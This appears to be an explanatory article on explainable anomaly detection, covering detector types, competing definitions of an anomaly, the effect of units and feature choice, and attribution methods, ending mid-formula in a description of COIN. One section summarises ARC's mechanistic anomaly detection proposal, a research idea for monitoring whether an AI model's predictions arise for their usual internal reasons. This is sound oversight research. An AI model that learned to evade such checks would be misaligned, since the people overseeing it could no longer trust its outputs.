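# Explainable anomaly detection: what counts as an anomaly, how explanations are tested, and what Shapley attributions cost

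## How anomaly detectors work and what an explanation adds

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for records that look unlike the rest of a data set. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, network operators to catch intruders, and factories to spot damaged products. Explainable anomaly detection also shows why a record stood out. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2022) reviewed more than 150 papers and concluded that two decades of work had focused mostly on accuracy, which left practitioners to find the reasons for themselves.

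### Records, scores and thresholds

A detector is a model that gives each record an anomaly score, with higher scores for more unusual records. A record is one row of a table, such as a single payment, and its features are the columns, such as the amount, the shop and the time. Someone has to pick a threshold, and the system flags every record that scores above it.

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues argued in *LOF*, the paper behind one of the detectors described below, that a degree of being an outlier is often more meaningful than a simple yes or no. A degree also lets an operator rank the alarms and move the threshold as circumstances change. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from finance. A bank whose fraud analysts can handle only k alarms a day wants as many real frauds as possible among the k highest scores.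 A card company that freezes cards automatically wants to avoid angering customers, so it caps the share of false alarms and catches as much fraud as it can under that cap. Both firms could run the same detector with different thresholds.

The scores have no common unit, either. A 10 from one detector may be alarming and a 10 from another routine.

### Learning what is normal

Most detectors learn what normal records look like and score each new record by how far it departs from that. Training a classifier on labelled anomalies, such as past frauds, is difficult because such examples are scarce. Anomalies are rare, and labelling them takes the time of experts such as pathologists or engineers. Producing them on purpose is usually impractical, since few factories would damage a machine to get training data. Even a good collection of past cases rarely represents all other anomalies, because,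 as Ruff and colleagues point out, anything that is not normal counts as one. Fraudsters make this worse by designing payments to avoid detection. A few labelled anomalies, where a firm has them, can still improve detection a good deal.

Anomalies in the training data affect what a detector can catch. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, distinguishes two cases in *Novelty and Outlier Detection*. Novelty detection assumes clean training data, while outlier detection allows for anomalies in the data, so the detector has to fit the dense regions and ignore isolated records. Suppose a gang makes 5,000 nearly identical test payments with stolen card numbers. A detector trained on clean data can flag them all because nothing in its training data looked like them. If the payments are in the training data, they form a dense region of their own, and a detector that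 treats dense regions as normal will tend to miss them.

Clean data are rare in practice, and data described as clean are usually only assumed to be mostly normal. Use of the term "semi-supervised" is also inconsistent. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, use it for learning from normal records only, while Ruff and colleagues find that usage confusing and reserve the term for learning from unlabelled data plus a few labelled records.

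### Four detectors

**Nearest-neighbour distance** scores a record by its distance from its k closest training records, so a payment with no close neighbours scores high.

**Local outlier factor** (LOF) divides the average density of records around a payment's neighbours by the density around the payment itself. A score near 1 is unremarkable, and a much larger score suggests an outlier. A payment a short distance from a very tight cluster can therefore score higher than one farther from its neighbours in a region where all records are spread out.

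**Isolation forest** builds many random trees. In each tree, it repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, until records stand alone. It gives high anomaly scores to records that need few splits on average. Liu (2017) reasons in *Anomaly detection using isolation* that anomalies are easy to isolate because they are few and different.

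**An autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the record from them. After training on mostly normal records, it rebuilds normal ones well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt feature values.

No detector is best on all data. Ruff and colleagues compared nine methods on images, measuring the probability that a method scores a random anomalous image higher than a random normal one. On photographs of toothbrushes, principal component analysis (a simple linear method) reached 98.3% and an autoencoder 49.4%, no better than chance. On handwritten digits blurred as if through glass, the autoencoder reached 99.6% and the linear method 70.7%. Practitioners will probably keep using very different detectors for different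 jobs, which makes it hard to design one explanation method for all of them.

### A card payment with a score of 10

In the example used below, a bank describes each card payment by three features: the amount a, the shop's usual price level p, and the hour h. The bank standardises each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 0 is average and a value of 2 is two standard deviations above average.

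One payment has a = 2, p = −1 and h = 1. It is a large payment at a cheap shop, a little later in the day than usual. Among normal payments, amount and price level have a correlation of 0.5, because people tend to spend more in expensive shops. The gap a − p then has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and so a standard deviation of 1. The bank's detector uses that gap:

score = (a − p)² + h² = 3² + 1² = 10

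The threshold is 9, so the bank flags the payment.

No single feature of this payment is extreme. If normal values follow a bell curve, about one payment in 44 has an amount at least this high, one in six has a price level this low, and one in six comes this late. The combination of a high amount and a low price level is much rarer, since only about one normal payment in 740 exceeds the shop's price level by three standard deviations or more. A bank that checked each feature separately against a limit of three standard deviations would have missed this payment.

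The threshold also flags some normal payments. If the gap and the hour are independent and both follow bell curves, about 1.1% of normal payments score above 9. A bank with 100,000 normal payments a day would get about 1,100 false alarms, and somebody has to look at them.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose the analyst who opens this alarm sees only "10". She knows little more than that the payment scored above the threshold. A payment whose amount fits the shop exactly, but which was made at an hour 3.16 standard deviations from the average, gets the same score. She might ask the cardholder about the purchase in one case and check for foreign travel in the other, but she can't tell from the score which case she has.

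An analyst can look at every feature when a record has only three, but real records may have thousands. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) argue in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* that she can then fail to recognise a true anomaly on her screen. Her misses add to the detector's. If the detector flags 90% of frauds and she recognises 70% of those, the bank catches 63%.

An explanation can take several forms, each useful in its own way.

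An attribution gives each feature a share of the score. Here the hour would get 1, and a method such as Shapley values, a sharing rule from game theory, would divide the remaining 9 between the amount and the price level. The analyst can start with the largest share and work down. Takeishi and Kawahara acknowledge that attribution is a substitute for rigorously identifying the faulty feature, which would take a causal model of the system, and in practice there often isn't one.

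A rule states the condition for an alarm. For a payment at this hour, the exact condition is that amount and price level differ by more than 2.83 standard deviations, since the squared gap must exceed 8. The analyst can see how far the payment exceeded the threshold and apply the same condition to other payments made at that hour. *Exathlon* (2020), a benchmark for explaining anomalies in time series, treats an explanation as a human-readable formula of this kind and measures its conciseness by the number of features in it. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) distinguishes explaining why a model flagged a particular record from explaining the model as a whole.

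An explanation can compare the payment with a similar one. Li and colleagues call such explanations sample-based, and their examples include the nearest normal record. For this alarm, that might be a much smaller payment at the same shop and hour. A past payment that turned out to involve a stolen card would help in a different way, because its outcome is known.

An explanation can be a written sentence, such as "This is a large payment for a shop with low prices, made slightly later than usual." Developers have begun to use language models to write these sentences. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) describes HuntGPT, a cybersecurity system that combines a machine-learning detector with explanation methods and a language model. A sentence is the easiest form of explanation to read, but even a fluent one can be based on a wrong attribution.

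None of these forms settles whether the payment is fraud, since the cardholder may have bought forty sandwiches for an office party. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) distinguishes explanation, which is mainly a task for an algorithm, from interpretation, which is mainly a task for a human. There are also competing definitions of what should count as an anomaly.

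### Built-in and post hoc explanations

Built-in explanations use quantities that the detector computes while scoring. The bank's score is a sum of two terms, so anyone can see that the mismatch between amount and price level contributed 9 and the hour contributed 1. This explanation needs no extra computation and describes the actual calculation, but the formula doesn't show how to divide the 9 between amount and price level.

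An autoencoder's reconstruction error is a sum over features, so it can be divided by feature, but the division can mislead. A purely linear autoencoder that must compress amount and price level into one number does best on these data by keeping their average, so it reconstructs the payment with 0.5 in both places. Each feature is then off by 1.5 and gets an error of 2.25. The two errors are equal for every payment, whichever feature was at fault. More generally, Takeishi and Kawahara warn that a normal feature can show a large reconstruction error when a feature correlated with it is anomalous.

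A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after detection. Isolation forest is a typical candidate, since its hundreds of random trees are hard to read. Some explainers work only with a particular detector, while others, which *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) calls "detector-agnostic", work with any detector. Detector-agnostic explainers need extra computation, and their explanations may not match what the detector did.

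### Removing a feature

Many post hoc methods are based on removing a feature and measuring how far the score falls. But most detectors cannot run with a feature missing. The formula (a − p)² + h² has no value when a is blank, and an autoencoder needs a number at every input.

Some detectors estimate the probability density of normal records, and for simple densities they can ignore a feature by summing over all its possible values. Siddiqui and colleagues build their explanations on detectors of this kind. One could also train a separate detector for every subset of features, but there are 8 subsets for three features and over a billion for thirty.

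The usual way out is to put another number in the gap. That number is the reference value, and "removing" a feature nearly always means swapping its observed value for a reference value. For standardised features a natural choice is 0, the average. The flagged payment then gives:

| Feature set to 0 | New score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2 | 8 |
| Price level | 5 | 5 |
| Hour | 9 | 1 |

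The amount matters most by this test. But the falls in the score add up to 14, and the score was only 10. Amount and price level jointly produce part of the mismatch, and removing either one removes all of that part, so the test counts it twice. A proper attribution needs a rule for dividing that part between them.

The choice of reference value also varies. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 explanation methods and found many ways of removing a feature, including setting it to zero or a user-defined default and averaging over the data. SHAP, a popular software library for attributions, averages by default. In the payment example, this would mean substituting the amounts of many normal payments in turn and taking the mean score, which is 3. Takeishi and Kawahara instead look for nearby values that make the anomaly score as low as possible. If any amount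 counts as nearby, the lowest score is 1, at an amount of −1, which matches the shop's price level.

So removing the amount lowers the score by 7, 8 or 9, depending on the value that replaces it, even though the detector and the payment stay the same. The payment example uses a reference value of 0 unless another is named.

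## What an anomaly is, and why the answer depends on the application

The bank flagged the payment because its score of 10 exceeded the threshold of 9. Whether the payment is an anomaly is a separate question, which researchers answer in different ways.

### Two definitions

In a much-quoted definition, the statistician D. M. Hawkins described an outlier as an observation that differs so much from the rest "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism" (*Identification of Outliers*, 1980). Emmott, Das and colleagues cite it in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) as a good statement of what most detection research assumes.

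Hawkins's definition concerns what caused an observation. A thief using a stolen card, for example, is a different mechanism from a cardholder buying lunch. But the bank cannot observe the mechanism, and the definition does not specify how far a transaction must deviate from others to count as an anomaly.

The other common definition uses probability. Ruff and colleagues write p⁺(x) for the probability density of normal records at x, which is high where normal records crowd together and low where they are sparse. The set of anomalies is then

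A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

where the user picks τ so that few normal records fall into A. If normal values follow a bell curve and the user accepts 5% of them in A, then A is everything more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. A computer can apply this definition once it has an estimate of p⁺, but the definition leaves causes out.

A payment can be anomalous under either definition without being anomalous under the other. When a cardholder buys a piano once in her life, the payment has very low density but comes from the usual mechanism. A payment by a thief at her usual petrol station, at her usual hour, has high density even though it comes from a different mechanism. Emmott and colleagues call the assumption that statistical outliers are the records the user wants "outliers-as-targets". They expect it to fail when adversaries try to blend in, or when many anomalies come from one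 source and form a dense cluster, as the gang's 5,000 test payments did. They therefore want the anomalies in a test data set to come from a different real process, and reject test sets that use the tails of the normal data as anomalies.

Some authors use separate words for these cases. In an example from Ruff and colleagues where the normal records are cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare existing breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. They drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three. It still matters to the person who reads the alarm, since she may want to investigate an anomaly, delete an outlier and retrain the detector on a novelty.

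### Points, contexts and groups

Researchers also sort anomalies by what has to be compared with what.

A **point anomaly** is a single record that is unusual among all records, such as a payment of a million euros.

A **contextual anomaly** is a record that is unusual only given some circumstance t, so the relevant density is the conditional density p⁺(x | t). Ruff and colleagues give the example of a daily average temperature below freezing, which is anomalous in the Amazon rainforest but normal in Antarctica. The bank's payment is also a contextual anomaly. If amount and price level jointly follow a bell curve, the average amount at shops with this price level is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The payment is 2.9 of those standard deviations above that average. Only about one payment in 500 at such shops is as large, compared with one in 44 overall.

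A **group anomaly** is a set of records that is unusual as a set, even if each record looks normal. Twenty ordinary payments on one card within ten minutes would be an example. A detector that scores payments one at a time will miss them unless it uses a feature such as the number of payments on that card in the last ten minutes.

### What each detector counts as an anomaly

Few users write down a definition before they pick a detector, so the choice of detector often determines what counts as an anomaly. Depending on the detector, an anomaly is a record that is far from all others (nearest-neighbour distance), in a sparser region than its neighbours (local outlier factor), easy to isolate (isolation forest) or hard to reconstruct (autoencoder).

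These definitions often pick out the same records, but they can disagree. Suppose the payments in one group are 0.1 apart and those in another are 2 apart. Payment X is 1 away from the tight group, and payment Y is 3 away from the loose one. By plain distance, Y is more anomalous, at 3 against 1. If we divide each distance by the local spacing, which is roughly what the local outlier factor does, X is more anomalous, at 1/0.1 = 10 against 3/2 = 1.5.

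In a more extreme case, normal records form a ring and one record sits in the centre. The density of normal records there is zero and the nearest neighbour is a full radius away, so a nearest-neighbour detector ranks the central record first. A linear autoencoder that compresses the two coordinates into one number always rebuilds the average record perfectly. The centre of the ring is the average record, so the autoencoder gives it an anomaly score of 0, the lowest possible.

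Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, use such a ring to question how researchers compare detectors. Their deliberately trivial detector, Quantiles, scores a record by the share of its features that lie outside the middle 90% of the training data. It cannot find the record in the ring. It would also be of little use to the bank, because the flagged payment has only one feature outside that range, its amount, and about a quarter of normal payments have at least one. Yet on ADBench, a large collection of test data sets, Quantiles ranked second of five methods, some of them recent neural networks, and its results did not differ statistically significantly from those of the others. An average over many unrelated applications can evidently hide that a detector's definition of an anomaly is wrong for a particular one.

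The evidence is mixed on which detector users should choose for a given type of anomaly. Röchner and colleagues report that in ADBench's experiments with artificial anomalies, the local outlier factor did best on local anomalies (those unusual only for their neighbourhood) and nearest-neighbour distance did best on global ones. They also cite a comparison by Bouman and colleagues in which nearest-neighbour distance did best on data sets with local anomalies, and a variant of isolation forest did best on those with global ones.

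### A definition from the data alone

Ralph Foorthuis thinks much of this vagueness is avoidable. His *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) reviews some 250 years of literature and proposes a typology meant to hold in any domain. It defines each type of anomaly by properties of the data, without reference to causes, algorithms or the analyst's wishes.

The typology has five dimensions. Three of them produce the main types:

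- **Type of data.** The unusual features may be numbers, categories or a mixture.
- **Cardinality of relationship.** One feature may be unusual by itself, like the height of a person 246 cm tall, or only the combination may be, like a ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall.
- **Level.** The anomaly may be a single record or a whole group, such as a winter with many unusually warm days.

An anomaly can be a single value, a combination of values or a group, and each can occur in three types of data, which makes nine basic types. The other two dimensions, the structure of the data (independent rows, a time series, a network or a map) and their distribution, divide these into 63 subtypes. The bank's payment is a "multidimensional numerical anomaly" because no single value is extreme. For categorical data, a shorter account, *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021), gives the example of a dog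 recorded as male, a puppy and pregnant.

A good argument for leaving causes out of the definition is that an analyst usually can't tell from the data whether an extreme value is a typing error, a rare but genuine event or the result of another mechanism. Definitions like Hawkins's therefore leave much to personal judgement, whereas two people with the same table can settle whether a value is extreme or a combination of values is rare.

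The typology also covers cases that a simple density rule gets wrong. If most records are scattered noise, a small dense cluster is the anomaly. In a column where almost every value is unique, a repeated value is the anomaly. Knowing the type also partly explains the anomaly, because an analyst who knows that the combination of values is unusual won't waste time looking for an extreme amount.

Foorthuis goes further and describes such anomalies as "universally deviant, regardless of the given problem". This is harder to accept because his typology starts from a finished table. He assumes the data are unaltered, since rescaling, taking logarithms and converting data types can all change which anomalies appear. But someone still has to decide which records go into the table, which features and units describe them, and which deviations should raise an alarm. According to the argument that anomalies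 depend on the application, each of these decisions can turn an anomaly into a normal record, and none can be made from the data alone.

### Unusual compared with what?

Whether a record is anomalous can depend on the population it is compared with. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Out of Context* that abnormality is a relation between an observation and its circumstances. In one of their examples, a camera films a museum gallery. At night, a guard on patrol is normal there but a stranger is not. During opening hours, a visitor may kneel without arousing suspicion, but a kneeling member of staff looks odd.

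Pooling data from different circumstances can hide serious anomalies. Suppose a patient's heart rate averages 65 beats a minute at rest, with a standard deviation of 8, and 140 during exercise, with a standard deviation of 15. She exercises 10% of the time. A rate of 140 at rest is more than nine standard deviations above her resting average and could be an emergency. But 140 is common in the pooled data, where its density is nearly 40 times that of 95, a rate she rarely reaches either at rest or during exercise. A detector trained on heart rates alone would therefore flag a rate of 95 but miss a rate of 140 at rest.

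One objection is that context is just another column. Foorthuis treats contextual anomalies as a special case of unusual combinations, and if the hospital records whether the patient is exercising, 140 at rest is a rare combination that a detector can find. Wilkinghoff and colleagues consider the related objection that a sufficiently large model will learn the context by itself. They reply that the model still learns how common each record is overall, not how common it is in its circumstances.

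The objection is partly right, because a model that has learned how records and contexts occur together also contains the conditional density, p(x | c) = p(x, c) / p(c). But someone still has to choose which density to use, and the choice affects which payments look anomalous. For example, a payment with a = 3, p = 3 and h = 0 is an expensive purchase at an expensive shop at an average hour. Under the bell-curve assumption, its overall density is less than half that of the flagged payment, mainly because such expensive shops are rare. The amount is only somewhat high for the shop, where about one payment in 24 is at least as large, and the bank's own detector gives the payment a score of 0. Whether it is an anomaly depends on whether the bank wants to flag payments at rare shops, which can't be determined from data alone.

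Another objection is that some records are wrong in every application. Wilkinghoff and colleagues grant that some anomalies may violate physical limits or safety conditions under all circumstances, and that a detector without context may then be preferable because it is simpler. The pregnant male puppy is probably such a case. But an impossible value need not be rare. If clerks enter 1 January 1900 whenever they don't know a customer's birthday, that date may be the most common one in the table. A rule that no living customer is that old will catch it, and that rule comes from knowledge about people. Impossible records are therefore a real but fairly small exception to the argument, and simple validity checks often handle them better than a detector does.

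### Features and units

Without labelled examples, a user can't show a detector what she is looking for. Emmott and colleagues conclude that she then defines the task only through her choice of features. The bank in effect asked for purchases that don't fit the shop when it included the shop's price level. If it had left that feature out and used a² + h² as its score, the payment would have scored 5 and passed.

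Including every available feature doesn't solve the problem, because each additional feature gives normal records another chance to look odd. With 3 independent features that follow bell curves, 0.8% of normal records have at least one value more than three standard deviations from the average, and with 100 features, 24% do. Emmott and colleagues also point out a problem with choosing only the relevant features: a user who knew exactly which features mark her targets would hardly need an anomaly detector.

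The scale on which a feature is recorded also matters. Suppose the waits between a customer's payments average one day and follow an exponential distribution, so that a wait of x days has density e^(−x). A wait of 0.01 days, about 14 minutes, then has a higher density than a wait of 3 days. If the bank records the logarithm of the wait instead, the density becomes x·e^(−x), and the 3-day wait has the higher density.

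| Wait | Density in days | Density in log units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 days | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 3 days | 0.05 | 0.149 |

The long wait has a density 20 times lower than the short wait when both are measured in days, but in log units the short wait's density is 15 times lower. A bank that flags low densities would therefore flag different payments depending on whether it stores the same waits in days or in log units.

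This happens because density is probability divided by width. About 1% of waits fall between 0.01 and 0.02 days, and about 4.7% fall between 3 and 6 days. Those percentages are the same whether waits are measured in days or on a log scale. In days, the second interval is 300 times as wide as the first, but on a log scale the two are equally wide because each spans a doubling.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that re-expressing the data can change which records look anomalous. When an invertible function f re-expresses the data, a record's new density is its old density divided by the factor by which f stretches the space around it. A suitable f can therefore give the records almost any densities, and so any ranking. For example, replacing each wait by its percentile makes all densities equal, so no wait stands out. With two or more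 features, f can even swap the densities of a normal record and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This holds even for a perfect model of the data, so more data or a better model won't remove the problem. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection relies on unstated assumptions about representation.

Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) note in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that shifting and rescaling the data leave the order of densities unchanged. A density ranking is therefore the same whether time is measured in days, in hours or in standard deviations. Rescaling can, however, change rankings based on distance. If the bank measured the amount in standard deviations and the time of day in minutes, the time of day would decide almost every nearest-neighbour score.

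The waiting-time example uses two ordinary scales, days and log days, and statisticians routinely take logarithms of money too. Le Lan and Dinh admit that people rarely choose a unit designed to fool a detector, but the example doesn't depend on one. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, tried a similarly ordinary change on photographs, switching between two standard ways of encoding colour. Over 20 images, this shifted the density by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, an earlier study found an average gap of 1.07 between the photographs a model had learned from and the images of house numbers it was supposed to reject. A change of colour encoding could thus move some images from one side of a threshold to the other.

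Kasieczka and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a density model on normal records drawn from one bell curve, then tested them on anomalies drawn from another, shifted by one standard deviation. Both detectors performed reasonably on the original values, but failed to find the anomalies after the physicists replaced those values with percentiles. They built these cases to be extreme, and the effect was smaller but still noticeable on simulated collider data.

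A better objection is that some scores don't depend on units. If q is the density of anomalies, the ratio p(x)/q(x) stays the same under any invertible change of variable, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. Suppose the bank expects fraud to follow long silences, with an average wait of 10 days. The ratio is then 9.9 for the short wait and 0.67 for the long one, in days or in log units, and the lower ratio makes the long wait more suspicious. If the bank instead expects software that tries stolen cards about every 14 minutes, the short wait is more suspicious.

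So the ratio solves the problem of units, but only if the user specifies where she expects anomalies to be. In a sense, using plain density also involves an assumption about where they are, though the user never states it. Ruff and colleagues note that several standard detectors implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space. That assumption depends on the units, because anomalies spread evenly over days are not spread evenly over log days.

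Kasieczka and colleagues describe a way to avoid the guess when a second data set is available. They trained their third detector, a classifier, to tell a purely normal sample from a mixed one in which 10% of records were anomalies. It learned the ratio from the data and performed equally well in all units. But many applications have no purely normal sample or have far fewer anomalies than that, and the authors note that ordinary detectors hold up better when anomalies are very scarce.

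Dauncey and colleagues instead measure how strongly a record would change a model's parameters if the model trained on it. The stretching factor doesn't involve the parameters, so it drops out, and no guess about anomalies is necessary. On most of their combinations of model and image collection, this did better than a test that flags densities too far from the average in either direction. The method also solves the problem in the units example, because the user no longer has to choose units. She still has to choose a model, however, and they caution that assumptions about which records resemble each other often remain in its parameters.

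### Anomalies for a purpose

People can want different things from the same data, even when the population, features and units are fixed. One example is the SNAD project, which uses machine learning to search sky surveys for unusual objects. In *SNAD*, Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) use "outlier" for anything an algorithm scores highly and "anomaly" for an object or event of scientific interest.

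The project needed both words because many of the outliers it found had no astronomical value. In one of its studies, 68% of the outliers the team examined were bogus light curves (records of an object's brightness over time) caused by image defects, processing errors and similar problems.

Later projects looked for different things in the same survey, the Zwicky Transient Facility. In each of them, a different kind of object was the anomaly:

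- **Supernovae.** The team searched about 26.5 million light curves and inspected 2,100 outliers by eye. It found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, 57 of which it was the first to report.
- **Superluminous supernovae.** Starting from eight known examples of these exceptionally bright explosions, the team examined 120 candidates out of some 14 million objects and found eight promising ones, two of them previously unreported.
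- **Flares on small red stars.** A search of more than 35 million light curves produced 134 flares. Astronomers know such flares well, but in these data they are rare.
- **The artefacts themselves.** The team collected 1,127 images of defects so that others could train software to recognise them. The rubbish of the first study had become the target.

Pruzhinskaya and colleagues add that the definition also depends on the expert. A supernova specialist may overlook an odd feature in a pulsating star's light curve that a specialist in such stars would notice immediately.

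A defender of Foorthuis could reply that none of this affects what an outlier is. A bogus light curve deviates from the others whether or not an astronomer cares, and the purpose only determines which outliers are worth examining. This is a fair point about terminology, and it is consistent with how SNAD uses the terms. The typology could classify each of those light curves, and two astronomers with the same table should classify them the same way.

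But the user's purpose soon changes the detector itself. SNAD's software shows an expert a highly scored object, records the expert's verdict and adjusts its model before picking the next object. After a few dozen verdicts, an expert looking for supernovae and another looking for flares can have detectors that rank the same light curve differently, even if they started from identical data. The SNAD team also trained a classifier on its labelled artefacts and gave the classifier's output to the detector as an extra feature, which considerably reduced the number of artefacts among the outliers. Banks similarly use analysts' verdicts on old alarms to improve the next version of a detector.

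Domain-independent definitions are therefore useful for describing a deviation once someone has chosen the data table, and they can make an explanation more precise, but they don't determine what a bank or an observatory should look for. Foorthuis acknowledges that detecting many domain-specific anomalies requires rules or labelled examples. He mentions a group of fraudulent traders who deal only among themselves until the price has risen, then sell to outsiders. Finding them takes a rule written by someone who knows the scheme. The detector's definition of an anomaly can easily differ from the user's, and an explainer may use yet another.

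### Anomalous reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), returns to Hawkins's idea of a different mechanism. It comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

In Christiano's example, an AI model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the trusted training cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Someone then proposes a new plan, and the model predicts that the cameras will again show a diamond. The diamond may stay in place, or a thief may swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so a detector that looks for unusual images will find nothing.

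The proposal is to explain, in terms of the model's internal calculations, why it predicts a diamond in the trusted cases, and then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction in each new case. If it doesn't, the new case is a mechanistic anomaly. More formally, let f be some property of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, researchers would ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the explanation accounts for.

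Unlike ordinary outlier detection, this approach can pass a strange input if its output arises for the normal reason, and flag an ordinary-looking input if its output does not. It would suit the case of the thief at the usual petrol station, whose payment is normal in every feature but happens for the wrong reason. However, a bank can't inspect the reasoning of the people who use its cards the way researchers can inspect every number inside a neural network.

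The definition still depends on which trusted cases and which property f someone picks. If the thief was already at work in the trusted cases, the normal explanation includes the swap. The larger difficulty is that ARC did not yet have an adequate formal notion of "explanation" when it published the idea, and Christiano wrote that finding such explanations might be impossible. A later overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its programme.

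## What counts as an explainable anomaly detection method

Li and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an anomaly that can apply when a bank explains an alarm. The user's definition covers what she wants to find, which she often can't write down precisely. The detector's definition covers whatever the detector responds to, and the explainer's covers whatever the explainer treats as anomalous when it produces a reason.

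Their example is a system for detecting card fraud. The bank wants to catch anyone who obtains goods, services or money by unethical means, including thieves and people who lie on a card application. Its detector flags only payments that are larger than any before or come from a new location, so it catches theft at best. For one flagged payment, the explainer gives the midnight timing as the reason.

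If the detector's definition of an anomaly differs from the bank's, the bank misses fraud and gets alarms it doesn't care about. The detector will miss someone who obtained a card with false papers and spends modest sums near home, but it will flag an honest customer on her first trip to Portugal.

If the detector and the explainer use different definitions of an anomaly, the analyst gets a misleading reason for the alarm. She might call the customer about the midnight payment, hear that he often shops online at night, and close the alarm without checking the location.

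The same thing can happen with the bank's detector from the payment example, which computes (a − p)² + h². A payment with a = 1.6, p = −1.6 and h = 2 scores 10.24 + 4 = 14.24. An explainer that selects the feature farthest from its average will select the hour. But the mismatch between amount and price level contributes 10.24, which already exceeds the threshold of 9, so the detector would have flagged this payment at any hour.

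### Explaining a detector or explaining a record

Li and colleagues define explainable anomaly detection as the extraction of "relevant knowledge from an anomaly detection model". This knowledge concerns relationships in the data or learned by the model, and it is relevant if it gives the end-user insight into the problem she is investigating. A printout of an autoencoder's weights contains knowledge about the model but wouldn't count, because it would give a fraud analyst no such insight.

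They then distinguish two cases. In the model case, a detector found the anomaly, and the explainer should show why the detector flagged it. The explainer's definition of an anomaly should therefore agree with the detector's. In the data case, an expert supplied the anomaly, and the explainer's definition should agree with the user's. For example, an auditor might provide an invoice she knows is fraudulent and ask what is unusual about it. The expert may also have got the record from software whose workings are confidential. The explainer then has only the data, and nobody can check whether its reasons match those of the hidden detector.

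This scheme conflicts with the definition, which requires knowledge drawn from a detection model. Li and colleagues say that in the data case the explainer extracts no knowledge from any such model, so the definition, read literally, excludes half of what the survey covers.

It seems better to widen the definition to "a detection model or the data" and to ask of every method which of the two it explains, because the answer determines what would make an explanation wrong. For example, "This is a large amount for a cheap shop" may be true of a payment but a false account of why the detector flagged it. The definition could instead stay as it is if the explainer's own model counted as a detection model. Li and colleagues describe explainers in the data case as surrogates for the unavailable detector, and many of these explainers build a small model of normal records. But the definition would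 then no longer settle which model the knowledge is about.

### Rankings and heat maps

The case for counting a bare ranking of records by anomaly score as an explanation is weak. An earlier survey by Panjei and colleagues counts rankings as a type of explanation, and the wording of Li and colleagues' definition would include them, since a ranking comes from a model and helps an analyst decide which alarm to open first. But Li and colleagues find that classification unintuitive. Elsewhere they describe anomaly explanation as finding out why a record is anomalous, which a ranking doesn't do.

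Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image by their importance to the score, have a better claim. Factories use them to locate defects, and Wang, Guo and colleagues count them as explanations in *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (2023). But the maps differ in how closely they follow the detector's calculation. Some video detectors predict the next frame and use the prediction error as the score, so a map of the error at each pixel shows exactly where the score came from. Attention maps are less direct. Many use gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to activity in each region of the network. Wang and colleagues warn that an attention map may cover a much larger area than the anomaly and can't show why the model was right or wrong. Even a network with random weights can produce a map that picks out the foreground object.

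So a heat map explains the model only by showing where it finds an anomaly, and some defects have no specific location. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag of screws with too few nuts. Each nut in the bag looks normal, so a map of abnormal patches has nothing to highlight.

Their own detector combines five scores, one of which comes from counting parts. It divides each score by the 99th percentile of that score on normal images, so that a result above 1 is unusual, and then combines the five results r₁ to r₅:

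S = (r₁⁶ + r₂⁶ + r₃⁶ + r₄⁶ + r₅⁶)^(1/6)

The sixth power lets the largest result dominate. If the counting result is 2 and the others are 0.8, S is 2.005, and counting supplies 98% of the sum inside the brackets. The detector can therefore report the count as the explanation, such as "label: 0 vs. 2", where 2 is the normal number. This explanation is built in, and for a missing part it is far more informative than a heat map. But it depends on accurate counting. For logical defects such as missing parts, the detector scored a random defective image above a random normal one 99% of the time for breakfast boxes but only 77% for bags of screws, whose small, similar parts are hard to count.

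### Explainers that never query the detector

COIN (Contextual Outlier Interpretation) is a harder case, because its developers and later reviewers disagree about what it explains. Liu, Shin and Hu (2017), in *Contextual Outlier Interpretation*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Find the normal records closest to the flagged record. In their experiments these were the nearest 8%.
2. Sort these neighbours into clusters, since a record can differ from one group in its amount and from another in its hour.
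3. Surround the flagged record with artificial records similar to it. For each cluster, train a linear classifier to separate the artificial records from the cluster, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
4. Read the importance of each feature from the weights.

The importance of feature m is

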